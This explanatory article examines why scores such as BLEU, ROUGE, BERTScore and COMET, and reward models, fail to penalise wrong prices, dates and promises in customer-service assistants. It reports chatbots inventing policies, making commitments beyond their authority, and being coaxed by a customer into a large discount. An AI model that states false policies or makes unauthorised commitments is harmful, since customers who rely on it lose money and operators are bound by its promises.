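# Why similarity and preference scores miss consequential factual errors in task-oriented assistants

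## Consequential errors and the scores assistants are given

A task-oriented assistant is a computer program that talks with users to complete a task, such as making a booking, arranging a refund or handling a support request. Airlines, shops, banks and clinics run them on their websites and messaging channels. Many newer assistants use large language models, which write each reply from scratch instead of choosing from a list of prepared sentences. Developers score these replies to compare versions of an assistant and to train new ones. Most of the usual scores measure either how closely a reply resembles a good reply written in advance or how much people like it. A reply can score well on both measures and still contain a false price or a promise the company never meant to make.

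The best-known example is the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died in Ontario, went to Air Canada's website to book a trip from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot correctly replied that the fares were available, but added that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the lower rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, where the policy ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week of the first purchase, and was still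 exchanging emails with the airline in February. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt received no refund from the airline.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

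In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool, were logged out whenever they switched devices, and some wrote to customer support. An AI system replying under the name "Sam" told them this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. According to Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025), no such policy existed, and reports of cancelled subscriptions spread with the story.

A German cosmetic clinic used a chatbot to answer questions and book appointments. When asked whether the clinic's two directors, "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot wrongly said yes and offered an appointment. Its answers also included two specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and has the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on its website. The clinic said its contractor had trained the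 chatbot only on the clinic's own web pages and similar texts, and both sides agreed that these did not contain the false claims. The court still held the clinic responsible and prohibited the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each further breach. In June 2026, the law firm CMS (2026) listed the judgment as not yet final.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses the Hamm and Air Canada rulings together because both reject the defence that the chatbot is a third party. It found no similar US decision, though a 2025 California statute already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

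Under the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a British firm is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. If the agent handles refunds, the guidance tells firms to have someone check that its decisions reflect "any differences in time limits or amounts due". New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued similar guidance in November 2026. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) illustrates it with a chatbot that promises a refund policy the business does not offer.

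### What makes an error consequential

A consequential error is a statement that conflicts with the record and that someone may act on, with harmful results. The record is the database entry, policy or contract that determines whether the statement is true. In Moffatt's case, the record was the bereavement policy and the action was buying two last-minute tickets. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full fare. The harm can fall on anyone. Cursor lost some of its customers over a login policy that did not exist, though the customers themselves probably lost little by believing in it.

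The second condition is that someone *may* act, and the law has two models for this. Negligent misrepresentation, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied it, requires that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered damage as a result. The German Unfair Competition Act requires only that a misleading statement be apt to lead a consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, so the association in Hamm did not need to find a patient who had booked because of the false titles. The German test suits evaluation better because whoever scores a reply has the reply and perhaps the record, but seldom learns what the user did next.

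Many of the most expensive errors are commitments, statements that bind the operator (the firm that runs the assistant) to do something or that a user may reasonably take to bind it. The second part of this definition draws on the law of agency. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, distinguishes a chatbot's actual authority, which is what the business has allowed it to do, from its apparent authority, which is what the business has led customers to believe it can do. Customers see only the apparent authority, but their belief in it must still be reasonable. Hinojosa relays a social media account of a customer who reportedly spent an hour coaxing a small British business's chatbot into a discount, pushed it up to 80 per cent, and then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. That customer has a weaker claim to have been misled than Moffatt, who asked one ordinary question and followed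 the instructions in the answer.

Hallucination is a broader and partly different category from consequential error. The word usually means content that a language model has made up, whether or not it does any harm. If an airline's assistant invents the wrong year for the airline's founding, the error is harmless because nobody will book differently because of it. An assistant may also accurately copy last year's cancellation fee from an outdated help page. It has made nothing up, but a customer who relies on the figure still loses money. Faults of style are easier to exclude, because a stiff, repetitive or overly apologetic reply may irritate the reader but doesn't contradict anything in the record.

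Omissions are harder to assess. The Competition and Markets Authority warns firms against misleading customers through what their agents leave out as well as what they state. Suppose the record allows free cancellation for 24 hours. The reply "You can cancel free of charge" drops the limit and is false for a customer on the second day, so it counts as a consequential error. A reply that confirms the booking and never mentions cancellation contradicts nothing, though it could cost the customer just as much. Omissions of this second kind are kept separate for a practical reason: a false statement can be found by comparing the reply with the record, but finding an omission first requires a list of what the reply should have contained.

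### Hard cases

A price that is wrong by one cent strictly meets the definition of a consequential error, because it conflicts with the record, someone may act on it, and the cost is a cent. A minimum amount would exclude it, but no single minimum would suit every trade. A one-cent error in the unit price of a screw comes to $1,000 on an order of 100,000. It is better to count the error and give it a low severity weight, which is a number of penalty points based on how bad an error is.

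Careful readers also miss small numerical errors, and the Moffatt decision contains two. The two fares it lists, $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used a total of $1,630.36 to correct a calculation that Moffatt had got right. Rivers also put the cost of the outbound flight at the reduced fare at $474.23, but its parts ($380, $62.12 and $22.11) add up to $464.23. Each error reduced the damages by $10, and the correct amount was $670.88.

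Suppose an assistant gives a wrong date, and the user spots it at once because they have the confirmation letter. The only result is an extra message. The reply still contains a consequential error, because the next user may have no letter, and whether an error counts as consequential cannot depend on who reads it. A study of what errors actually cost a company would record this one at close to zero, which is a legitimate but different measure. The clinic in Hamm made a similar argument in court, saying that the public knows AI answers are unreliable and would in any case look at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate, but the court upheld the claim in full.

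A reply can also mix true and false statements. "The fare is 240 dollars, and we will hold it for you until Friday" may give the right fare even though the airline doesn't hold fares. The definition applies to each statement separately, so only the promise counts as an error. A customer who relies on it and comes back on Thursday to find a fare of 310 dollars has lost 70 dollars. The Air Canada reply similarly combined real fares with an invented way to claim them. People who test customer-service systems call this fault overcommitting.

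In the last case, a firm decided to honour its chatbot's mistaken offer. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026), which draws on CBC News, reports that in 2026 Zach Giacomelli faced a large repair bill on a used BMW and asked the Toronto dealership that had sold it to him to buy it back. The dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", texted him an offer of 27,162.79 Canadian dollars. This was the amount he still owed on the car, which the chatbot had treated as the price after an employee's miscommunication. A salesperson then told Giacomelli that the dealership would pay 20,000 dollars at most, but it reinstated the higher offer after CBC News got in touch.

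Whether the dealership had to honour the offer is disputed. A lawyer consulted by CBC News thought it was reasonable to believe there was an agreement, since the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in". The dealers' association UCDA says no enforceable contract arose, because Giacomelli had answered with a higher counteroffer. The reply is classified the same way in either case, because it conflicted with what the dealership was willing to pay when it was sent, and honouring it only moved a cost of about 7,000 dollars from the customer to the firm. If a firm goes further and adopts a mistaken promise as its policy, the record changes, and the same reply is true the next time. An evaluator therefore needs the record as it stood when the assistant replied.

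The figure of 27,162.79 was correct to the cent as a debt, so checking only whether it appeared somewhere in the customer's file would not have caught the error.

### The running example

Very different kinds of scores can be compared on one small example. A customer asks about a refund, and the record shows that 180 dollars is due by 14 March. The correct reply and three variants of it follow.

| Version | Reply | Compared with the record |
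|---|---|---|
| Correct reply | Your refund of 180 dollars will arrive by 14 March. | Agrees |
| Wrong price | Your refund of 810 dollars will arrive by 14 March. | Conflicts; the amount is 630 dollars too high |
| Harmless synonym | Your refund of 180 dollars shall arrive by 14 March. | Agrees |
| Correct paraphrase | We will send you 180 dollars by 14 March. | Agrees |

The version with the wrong price swaps two digits. A customer who believes it may spend money they will not receive or insist that the company pay the difference, and the sentence is a commitment on any reading. The version with the harmless synonym also changes only one word, "will" to "shall", and sounds a little old-fashioned. The paraphrase rewords the sentence but keeps the amount and the date, the only details the record specifies. A score useful for this work should be much lower for the wrong price than for the other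 two versions.

### The kinds of score

To calculate several of the scores, developers compare the system's output with a reference, which is a reply or translation that someone has written in advance. The correct reply in the table can serve as the reference here. Test collections for translation, summarisation and dialogue often come with references, so a team can score thousands of outputs without asking anyone to read them.

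An overlap score counts the words or characters that an output shares with its reference. BLEU, from machine translation, counts shared sequences of one to four words. ROUGE, from summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference the output covers, and chrF compares short sequences of characters. These scores take very little computation and give the same result every time, which helps explain why researchers adopted them for dialogue systems.

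A trained metric is a neural network that has learned from human quality scores to predict the score a person would give a new text. Two well-known examples, BLEURT and COMET, each take an output and a reference and return a number. COMET usually also takes the sentence being translated. Their designers wanted them to credit meaning that overlap scores miss, as when a good paraphrase shares few words with the reference. Translation research relies on them heavily.

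Other scores come directly from people. A Likert rating is a score for a quality such as helpfulness or fluency on a short ordered scale, usually from 1 to 5. Companies often collect these ratings in surveys after support chats, and researchers pay annotators for thousands of them. A preference is a judgement that one of two replies is better, so the judge doesn't have to decide what a 4 means. Developers use preferences to rank rival systems and as training data. A model judge, which is a language model prompted to rate or compare replies, can now do either task in a person's place for a fraction of the price.

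A reward model scores individual replies based on human preferences. Its developers train it on many pairs of replies in which someone has marked the better one, until it tends to score that one higher. They then train the assistant, a separate model, to produce replies that the reward model scores higher. A rating or an overlap score can mislead a team about an assistant it has already built, but the reward model's score helps determine how the assistant behaves. If a reply that mistakenly says 810 dollars earns as much reward as one that correctly says 180, this stage of training does nothing to discourage the mistake.

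## Scores that count matching words

The reply with the wrong price and the reply with "shall" each differ from the correct reply by one word. An overlap score depends only on how much of the text matches, so it doesn't penalize a wrong price more than an old-fashioned verb.

### BLEU on the running example

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2001 as a cheap substitute for human judgements of machine translation. A program splits each text into tokens (here the words, the numbers and the final full stop) and lists its n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, it calculates the precision, the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts, crediting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the reply "refund refund refund" would have perfect precision for single words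 if the reference contained "refund" even once.

The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Very short replies can have high precision while leaving out most of the content, so BLEU also includes a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the reply has at least as many tokens as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the reply. A reply identical to the reference scores 1. Researchers usually multiply scores by 100, so they report 0.70 as 70.

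The correct reply in the running example has 11 tokens, which form 10 adjacent pairs, 9 triples and 8 runs of four. Changing 180 to 810 stops one token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four from matching. Changing "will" to "shall" removes the same number of matches at each length.

| Reply | Single tokens | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 1 | 0.70 |
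| Harmless synonym | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Correct paraphrase | 7/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0.905 | 0.29 |

The paraphrase has 10 tokens, one fewer than the reference, so it gets a small brevity penalty. Most of the lost score comes from its different wording. The longest run of tokens it shares with the reference is "by 14 March" and the full stop. It gives both the amount and the date correctly but scores less than half as much as the reply with the wrong amount.

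A token's effect on BLEU depends on its position in the sentence but not on its meaning. A token in the middle belongs to ten n-grams, while a token at either end belongs to only four. If a reply promises the refund by 14 April instead of 14 March, the wrong word is next to the full stop, and BLEU is 0.81. Telling the customer to wait an extra month therefore lowers the score less than replacing "will" with "shall", which is nearer the middle of the sentence.

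### ROUGE and chrF

BLEU divides the number of matches by the number of n-grams in the reply. Lin designed ROUGE for summaries (*ROUGE*, 2004). Its basic version divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the reference instead, which gives a score called recall. Another version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps.

Lin illustrates the need for ROUGE-L with the reference sentence "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of adjacent words with it, so a score based on pairs rates them equally, even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. But it doesn't catch the refund error, because a wrong number leaves the word order intact. ROUGE-L recall is 10/11 for both the wrong price and the synonym, and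 6/11 for the paraphrase.

Recall also fails to penalize invented commitments. Suppose the assistant sends the correct reply and adds "Your next order is free." Recall remains perfect because the reply still contains every word of the reference. BLEU falls to 0.61 because the reply is longer, but it falls by the same amount if the added sentence is "Thanks for your patience today."

Maja Popović's chrF, from 2015, compares runs of one to six characters and combines precision with recall. It gives partial credit when two words share a stem, as "kill" and "killed" do, but also when two different amounts of money contain the same digits, as 180 and 810 do. With the usual settings, which ignore spaces and treat recall as twice as important as precision, the reply with the wrong price scores 0.89, slightly above the harmless synonym at 0.88 and well above the paraphrase at 0.47.

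### Differences treated as errors

The paraphrase scores low because all these scores treat any departure from the reference as a fault, even though the reference is only one of many replies the assistant could properly have sent. In translation, the source sentence limits the choice. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, point out that dialogue allows more valid replies than translation and that its test collections often supply only one reference. That reference may not even be a good reply. *DORA* (2021), which trains an assistant on such a collection, notes that the references are what people happened to write, not the best replies for achieving the user's goal. Its developers chose to prioritize completing tasks over a higher BLEU score.

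Scoring many replies together makes the problem worse. Researchers normally calculate BLEU for a whole test set, adding up the matches in all replies before dividing. If three assistants each answered many refund questions like the one in the example, their scores could rank them in the wrong order. The first copies the reference wording but misstates the amount in one reply out of ten, and scores about 97 out of 100. The second gets every amount right but always writes "shall", and scores 70. The third uses the correct paraphrase every time and scores 29. A team that chose by BLEU would pick the first assistant, although it is the only one that gives customers wrong amounts.

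Real assistants vary their wording far more than this and score much lower. On the MultiWOZ collection, discussed next, most of the systems that Nekvinda and Dušek re-examined scored between 11 and 23. At that level, a few wrong amounts affect the score much less than ordinary variation in phrasing does.

### Placeholders in place of values

The running example assumes that the scoring program reads the amount. In much of the research on task-oriented assistants it doesn't, because the researchers delexicalise the text first: they replace names, prices, times and other slot values with placeholders. Slots are the named fields that a task needs filled. The correct reply then becomes "Your refund of AMOUNT dollars will arrive by DATE." The reply with the wrong price becomes the same sentence, and its BLEU rises from 0.70 to a perfect 1. The version with "shall" gets 0.66. The paraphrase gets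 0, because it no longer shares any run of four tokens with the reference and one zero makes the whole product zero. (Programs that score single sentences often add a small correction to avoid this.)

MultiWOZ, the best-known case, contains about 10,000 conversations in which crowd workers, some playing the assistant, arranged trains, hotels, restaurants and the like around Cambridge. In one, a user books a train for three people at 75.10 pounds each, and the reference reply confirms the total: "It was 225.3 and your reference is AS5SBC8P." Once placeholders replace the price and the booking reference, a system could state any total and any code without changing its BLEU score. Nekvinda and Dušek report that all three standard scores for replies on MultiWOZ use delexicalised text, so errors in venue names do not affect them.

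There were good reasons for the practice. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a neural network to write sentences with slot tokens, which a program then replaced with the actual values. Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2017), in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*, built a complete restaurant assistant this way from only about 680 dialogues, which cost roughly 400 dollars to collect. A network could not learn the name, address and phone number of each of the 99 restaurants in the database from so few dialogues, but it could learn a sentence pattern that works for any restaurant, provided that the same token replaced every name in the training data.

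*Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019) applies the same reasoning to numbers and dates. Since a reply usually repeats these values word for word, they don't affect the wording of the rest of the sentence, and removing them shrinks the vocabulary the network must learn. Later networks could copy words from their input, but *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation* (2021) still favors placeholders for values rare or absent in the training data.

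In such a design the network cannot invent a price, because it writes only the placeholder PRICE and the program fills in the figure from the database entry it has selected. Comparing sentence patterns is therefore a fair test of what the network wrote, but not of the finished reply, which may describe the wrong train. If an assistant instead uses a large language model that writes the amounts itself, masking them before scoring hides the words in which the model can make its most serious mistakes.

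The masking is seldom complete. Nekvinda and Dušek found five styles of placeholder among 13 systems and show how each changes a reply about a gallery with free entry. Some keep the word "free", some keep the gallery's name, and one leaves the house number in front of the address placeholder. A false value can still affect BLEU wherever the original text remains. Placeholders can also hide the role a value plays. To compare the systems on equal terms, Nekvinda and Dušek had to merge similar placeholders, so a place of departure and a destination both became PLACE. A reply that reversed the direction of a train journey would then match its reference perfectly.

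Using another system's style of placeholder in the references shifted BLEU scores by up to about two points and sometimes changed the systems' ranking. UniConv beat MarCo by 18.3 to 17.8 with one style and lost by 17.9 to 19.0 with another, although each system's replies were the same in both comparisons.

Researchers often left out other kinds of evaluation that could have caught wrong values. For seven of the 13 systems, they reported only BLEU and the Inform and Success rates, which check whether the assistant offered a suitable venue or train and supplied the requested details. Only two of the 13 had been evaluated by humans on full dialogues. Nekvinda and Dušek could examine the code of 12 systems, and only four included a script for putting the values back, so it was hard to see what a customer would have received from the other eight.

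Nekvinda and Dušek also published a standard scoring program, which the official MultiWOZ project has adopted. The program makes scores comparable, but the text it scores is still delexicalised. *KRLS* (2022), which uses the program, adds BLEU to the average of the two rates to get a single score. A one-point gain in BLEU can offset a one-point loss in each rate, even if the gain comes entirely from phrasing.

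### More references and heavier weights

BLEU accepts several references and gives credit for n-grams found in any of them, while ROUGE uses the reference that matches best. If the paraphrase in the running example becomes a second reference, its score rises to 1, above the incorrect 810-dollar reply, which stays at 0.70. This helps only with wordings that someone has anticipated. "Expect 180 dollars from us by 14 March." is just as correct, yet its BLEU against both references is 0.32. More references would narrow the gap, but a person must prepare a new set for each customer because the amounts and dates differ. Adding references also doesn't lower the 810-dollar reply's score, since it only gives that reply more words to match.

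Giving some words more weight addresses the false amount more directly. *N-Gram Matching Metrics*, a bibliography of translation research, lists a 2004 proposal by Bogdan Babych and Anthony Hartley to weight BLEU's n-grams by frequency. Rare words tend to carry more information than common ones, and 180 is much rarer than "of". But "shall" is also rarer than "will", so weighting by rarity also raises the penalty for the harmless synonym.

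Giving numbers more weight avoids that problem. If each number counts as much as ten ordinary tokens, single-token precision is 19/29, or 0.66, for the wrong price, 0.97 for the synonym and 0.89 for the paraphrase. The three are now in the right order, with the wrong price clearly lowest. This change is easy and worthwhile for an assistant that mostly states amounts in a fixed format.

Counting exact word matches fails when the format varies. "Your refund of 180.00 dollars will arrive by 14 March" is correct, but "180.00" and "180" are different tokens, so it gets the same 0.66 as the reply with the wrong price. A program can convert amounts and dates to a standard form before comparing them, but the score still won't reflect how serious a mismatch is. An error of one dollar will lower it as much as an error of 630 dollars.

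Many consequential errors contain no wrong number. "Your refund of 180 dollars will not arrive by 14 March" gets 0.97 under the number weighting, the same as the synonym. The false advice that lost Jake Moffatt his bereavement fare depended on the words "already travelled". A correct number can also be attached to the wrong thing, as when the Toronto dealership's chatbot gave the amount a customer owed as its offer for his car. If a reference states both the debt and the offer, a reply that swaps the two figures still contains every correct number. Using longer n-grams would lower the score for the swap, but also for any harmless change of wording around the figures.

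### How widely researchers still use them

The people who use these scores already know about these faults. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 papers from 2023, starting from the established criticism that automatic scores miss incorrect names and numbers. BLEU and ROUGE were still the two most common families, with 95 and 92 of the 634 uses counted. For 76.9 per cent of all uses, the papers gave no reason for choosing the score, and for another 10.3 per cent the reason was that earlier work had used it.

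*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), the largest count so far, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four major conferences, and human annotators checked samples. Its main analysis covers 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. BLEU appears in 81.5 per cent of those on machine translation, though its share fell from 88.6 per cent in 2020 to 61.8 per cent in 2025. It was still the most frequent automatic score in dialogue generation, the category closest to task-oriented assistants. ROUGE remained one of the most used scores in summarisation. These figures cover only published research, and companies may test their own assistants differently.

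Yang and colleagues call this persistence "metric inertia" and trace part of it to old test collections with a single reference. Researchers also need scores they can compare with those in earlier papers. When they adopted newer scores, they usually kept reporting BLEU and ROUGE too. In 2025, 39.0 per cent of translation papers used the trained metric COMET.

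## Scores from embeddings and trained metrics

BERTScore compares words by their typical use instead of their spelling, and BLEURT and COMET are trained on human quality scores. All three score correct paraphrases more fairly than BLEU does, but a wrong amount in an otherwise perfect sentence may still lower the score only slightly.

### BERTScore on the running example

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network uses to represent a word or a longer text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar embeddings. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, a word's embedding also depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" has one embedding in "river bank" and another in "bank transfer". We can treat each embedding as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the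 angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Tianyi Zhang and four colleagues published BERTScore in 2020. The program splits the reply and the reference into tokens and computes a vector for each token in its context. For every token in the reference, it finds the token in the reply with the highest cosine. This matching is greedy, meaning that each token takes its best partner even if another token has already taken it. The average of these cosines is the recall. If the reference has tokens w₁ to wₘ and the reply has tokens v₁ to vₙ, then

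Recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, vⱼ)

Matching in the other direction, from the reply to the reference, gives precision. The final score is usually F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose that in the reply with the wrong price, 810 matches 180 with an illustrative cosine of 0.85 and the 10 unchanged tokens match perfectly. (In practice they would match slightly less well, because their context has changed.) Precision and recall are both (10 + 0.85)/11, so the score is 0.986. If "shall" matches "will" at 0.95, the reply with the harmless synonym scores 0.995, which is less than 0.01 higher. In the paraphrase, seven tokens also occur in the reference. If these match perfectly and the others match at 0.6, the paraphrase scores 0.87, far above its BLEU of 0.29 but still below the reply with the wrong price.

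Averaging limits how much one token can affect the score. Even if 810 matched nothing, the score would be 10/11, or 0.91. The error has less effect in a longer reply. With 50 tokens and the same cosine of 0.85, the score is 0.997. An assistant that adds a greeting, an apology and an offer of further help would lose less for the same wrong amount.

BERTScore can give some tokens more weight, usually the rare ones. If the amount counted as much as ten ordinary tokens, the wrong price would score 0.925 and the paraphrase 0.928. The paraphrase would then correctly rank higher, but only by 0.003, and a slightly freer paraphrase would rank below the wrong price.

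### What the vectors retain about numbers

Real cosines for numbers can be higher than 0.85. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a sentence reporting a 2% increase in revenue with the same sentence reporting 20%, and BERTScore gave the pair 0.97. It also compared "Revenue increased by 4%" with 40% and 3.56% versions of the sentence. The 40% version scored 0.976 and the 3.56% version 0.964, although 3.56 is much closer to 4. BERT splits 3.56 into three tokens, while 4 and 40 are one token each, so the closer value gets the lower score.

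To test this on a larger scale, Huang and colleagues changed the numbers in thousands of sentences from company filings, financial news and social media. For each sentence, they checked whether BERTScore ranked the version with the closest number above the version with the most distant one. It did so for 92 per cent of random changes and 83 per cent of rule-based ones, such as shifting a date or multiplying an amount by ten. They then compared changes across two different sentences, where the smaller change should score higher. Accuracy fell to 67 per cent for random changes and 48 per cent for rule-based ones, when guessing would give 50. A version of BERT further trained on financial documents did about as well.

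The vectors evidently contain some information about the size of a number, but it is too weak to compare errors in different sentences, which a team relies on when it averages scores over replies to many customers. Numerical distance is also a lenient standard for some outputs, such as booking codes, because a code with one wrong digit is no more useful than a code with six.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models that produce a single vector for a whole sentence. Its dataset, EmbedNum-1K, has 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers give Alice a stake of 20% or 5%. A model passes if the correct answer's vector is closer to the question's vector than the wrong answer's vector is. With the numbers written in 18 formats, the 13 models tested had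 a mean accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.5 by chance.

Models built on large language models had an average accuracy of 0.56, and smaller BERT-type models averaged 0.51. Accuracy varied considerably with number format. On numbers such as 0.8, the mean was 0.62 and the best model reached 0.74, while the mean on four-digit integers was exactly at chance. The collection has no questions about dates.

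EmbedNum-1K tests retrieval, the task of finding the text that answers a question. Choosing between 20% and 5% requires some understanding of "over 15%", whereas comparing a reply with a reference requires only noticing that two numbers differ. If the reference were identical to the correct refund reply, BERTScore would rank that reply above the 810-dollar version, because nothing scores higher than an exact copy. So 0.54 is not an estimate of how often embedding scores fail on such a pair. The result applies more directly when a developer has no reference and scores a reply by its closeness to the customer's question. It also suggests that a number has only a small effect on the vector of a whole sentence, the kind of vector COMET starts from.

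### How BLEURT and COMET learn to score

BERTScore uses a network that was not trained to judge quality. BLEURT, which Thibault Sellam and two colleagues at Google presented in 2020, adds that training. It is a version of BERT that reads the reference and the output together. Its developers first made millions of sentence pairs by damaging or rewording sentences from Wikipedia. They trained the network to predict several existing scores for each pair, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which are almost the same for a wrong price as for an old-fashioned verb. They trained it on human ratings of translations only after that.

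COMET, by Ricardo Rei and three colleagues, appeared in the same year. It uses XLM-R, a multilingual network, to turn the source sentence, the translation and the reference into one vector each. It then combines the three into a longer vector, which a final set of layers converts into a single number. One version learned to predict direct assessments, for which people rate each translation as a whole, and another learned to predict MQM scores, which are based on individual errors that annotators mark in the text.

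The training has no separate rule for facts. A network learns to penalize wrong numbers only if they are common enough in the training data and the raters noticed them and took off points. Suppose one translation in a hundred contains a wrong number, and raters lower its score by half a standard deviation. Ignoring these errors would add about 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, to the metric's average squared error, on a scale where the human scores have a variance of 1. Training would therefore do little to make the network penalize wrong numbers, and even less if the raters were careless.

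The human scores used to train COMET also come from translation. A customer-service assistant's reply has no source sentence in another language to give COMET, and the raters did not have to consider what a customer would lose by believing a false sentence.

### Translations that COMET chose

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for errors that COMET tolerates by letting it choose translations. Minimum Bayes risk decoding is a way to pick one translation from many candidates. The translation system produces a set of random samples for a sentence, 100 in this study. A metric then scores each candidate against every sample in the set, as if that sample were the reference, and the candidate with the highest average wins:

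y* = argmaxᵢ (1/|S|) × Σⱼ u(x, hᵢ, hⱼ)

Here x is the source sentence, hᵢ is a candidate, S is the set of samples and u is the metric. If most samples give the right year and the metric penalizes a wrong year heavily, a candidate with the wrong year should not be chosen. If the penalty is small, such a candidate can still be chosen for its wording. In one example, the German source says that a musician named Green left a band in 1970. The method chose a stiff translation with the right year when it used the overlap score chrF++, but a smoother one that gave the year as 1980 when it used COMET.

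The study used about 1,000 news sentences in each direction between English and German. Amrhein and Sennrich used a program to list every number that did not match between source and translation. They then checked the list by hand, because some mismatches are correct translations, as when "3 pm" becomes "15:00". The table gives the genuine errors as a share of all numbers.

| Metric that chose the translation | Numbers with a genuine error |
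|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on direct assessments | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on MQM scores | 16.6% |

The translation system and the samples were the same in all four cases, so the differences come from the metrics. The version of COMET trained on individual errors marked by humans did worst. That training evidently did not guarantee that COMET would penalize wrong numbers.

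Random samples contain more mistakes than the output of a translation system in normal use. Amrhein and Sennrich found the fewest mismatched numbers with beam search, the standard method, which looks for the most probable translation without using a metric. COMET's weakness may therefore matter less when a team only scores ordinary translations. It matters more when developers use COMET to select or train a system, because they then favor whatever errors it fails to penalize.

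In a second experiment, they measured the penalties directly. They made one small change to a correct human translation and recorded how much this moved its average COMET score against the 100 samples. These are the results for the version trained on direct assessments.

| Change to the translation | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced in a number | −0.024 | −0.011 |
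| Whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.040 |
| One letter replaced in a noun | −0.270 | −0.180 |
| Whole noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.347 |
| Unrelated sentence | −1.277 | −1.560 |

A wrong letter in a noun lowered COMET's score at least eleven times as much as a wrong digit did, although a reader can usually guess the misspelled word but cannot recover the right number. BLEU and chrF++ scores, by contrast, fell more for changed numbers than for changed nouns. COMET's result might have been due to the samples, which were poor substitutes for references, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with two human translations as references and made the changes in normal system output. The penalties grew, but a replaced digit still lowered the score by only 0.041 and 0.019, compared with 0.410 and 0.295 for a replaced letter in a noun.

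They also tried to repair the metric by adding about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to the roughly 640,000 original training examples. They lowered the human scores of the altered translations by a fixed penalty. A penalty of 0.2 helped slightly, and one of 0.5 helped more. With 0.8, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of error in numbers and names than to the same changes in nouns, but it still penalized replaced digits too little. When they used the retrained metric to choose translations, numbers matched the source more often than before. On this measure, it overtook chrF++ but stayed behind BLEU from German to English, and stayed behind both from English to German.

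Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that XLM-R learns very similar vectors for different numbers during its original training on raw text, and that later training can hardly undo this. The retrained versions agreed with human scores almost exactly as well as the original (their correlations differed by at most 0.006 on average), so a developer who looked only at that correlation would have seen no reason to prefer them.

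### The swapped-number test

An earlier test seems to contradict these findings. WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, runs a competition for metrics. In 2021 its organizers swapped numbers in copies of correct human translations and checked whether each metric scored the original or the altered copy higher. COMET usually scored the original higher.

Both results can be true because the two sentences in the WMT test were identical except for the number, so even a tiny penalty put them in the right order. Real candidates also differ in word choice, length and style, which all affect the score. Amrhein and Sennrich found that using a second correct human translation of the same sentence moved the score up or down by an average of 0.111, while replacing a digit moved it by 0.024 at most. If a sentence with a wrong digit has wording that COMET scores higher, it will usually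 outrank the correct sentence.

For the refund replies, a metric might likewise give 0.90 to "Your refund of 180 dollars will arrive by 14 March", 0.88 to the version with 810 dollars and 0.80 to the correct paraphrase. It would pass a swapped-number test but still rank an assistant that misstates the amount above one that states it correctly in different words. A useful score must drop more for a wrong amount than it normally varies among correct replies.

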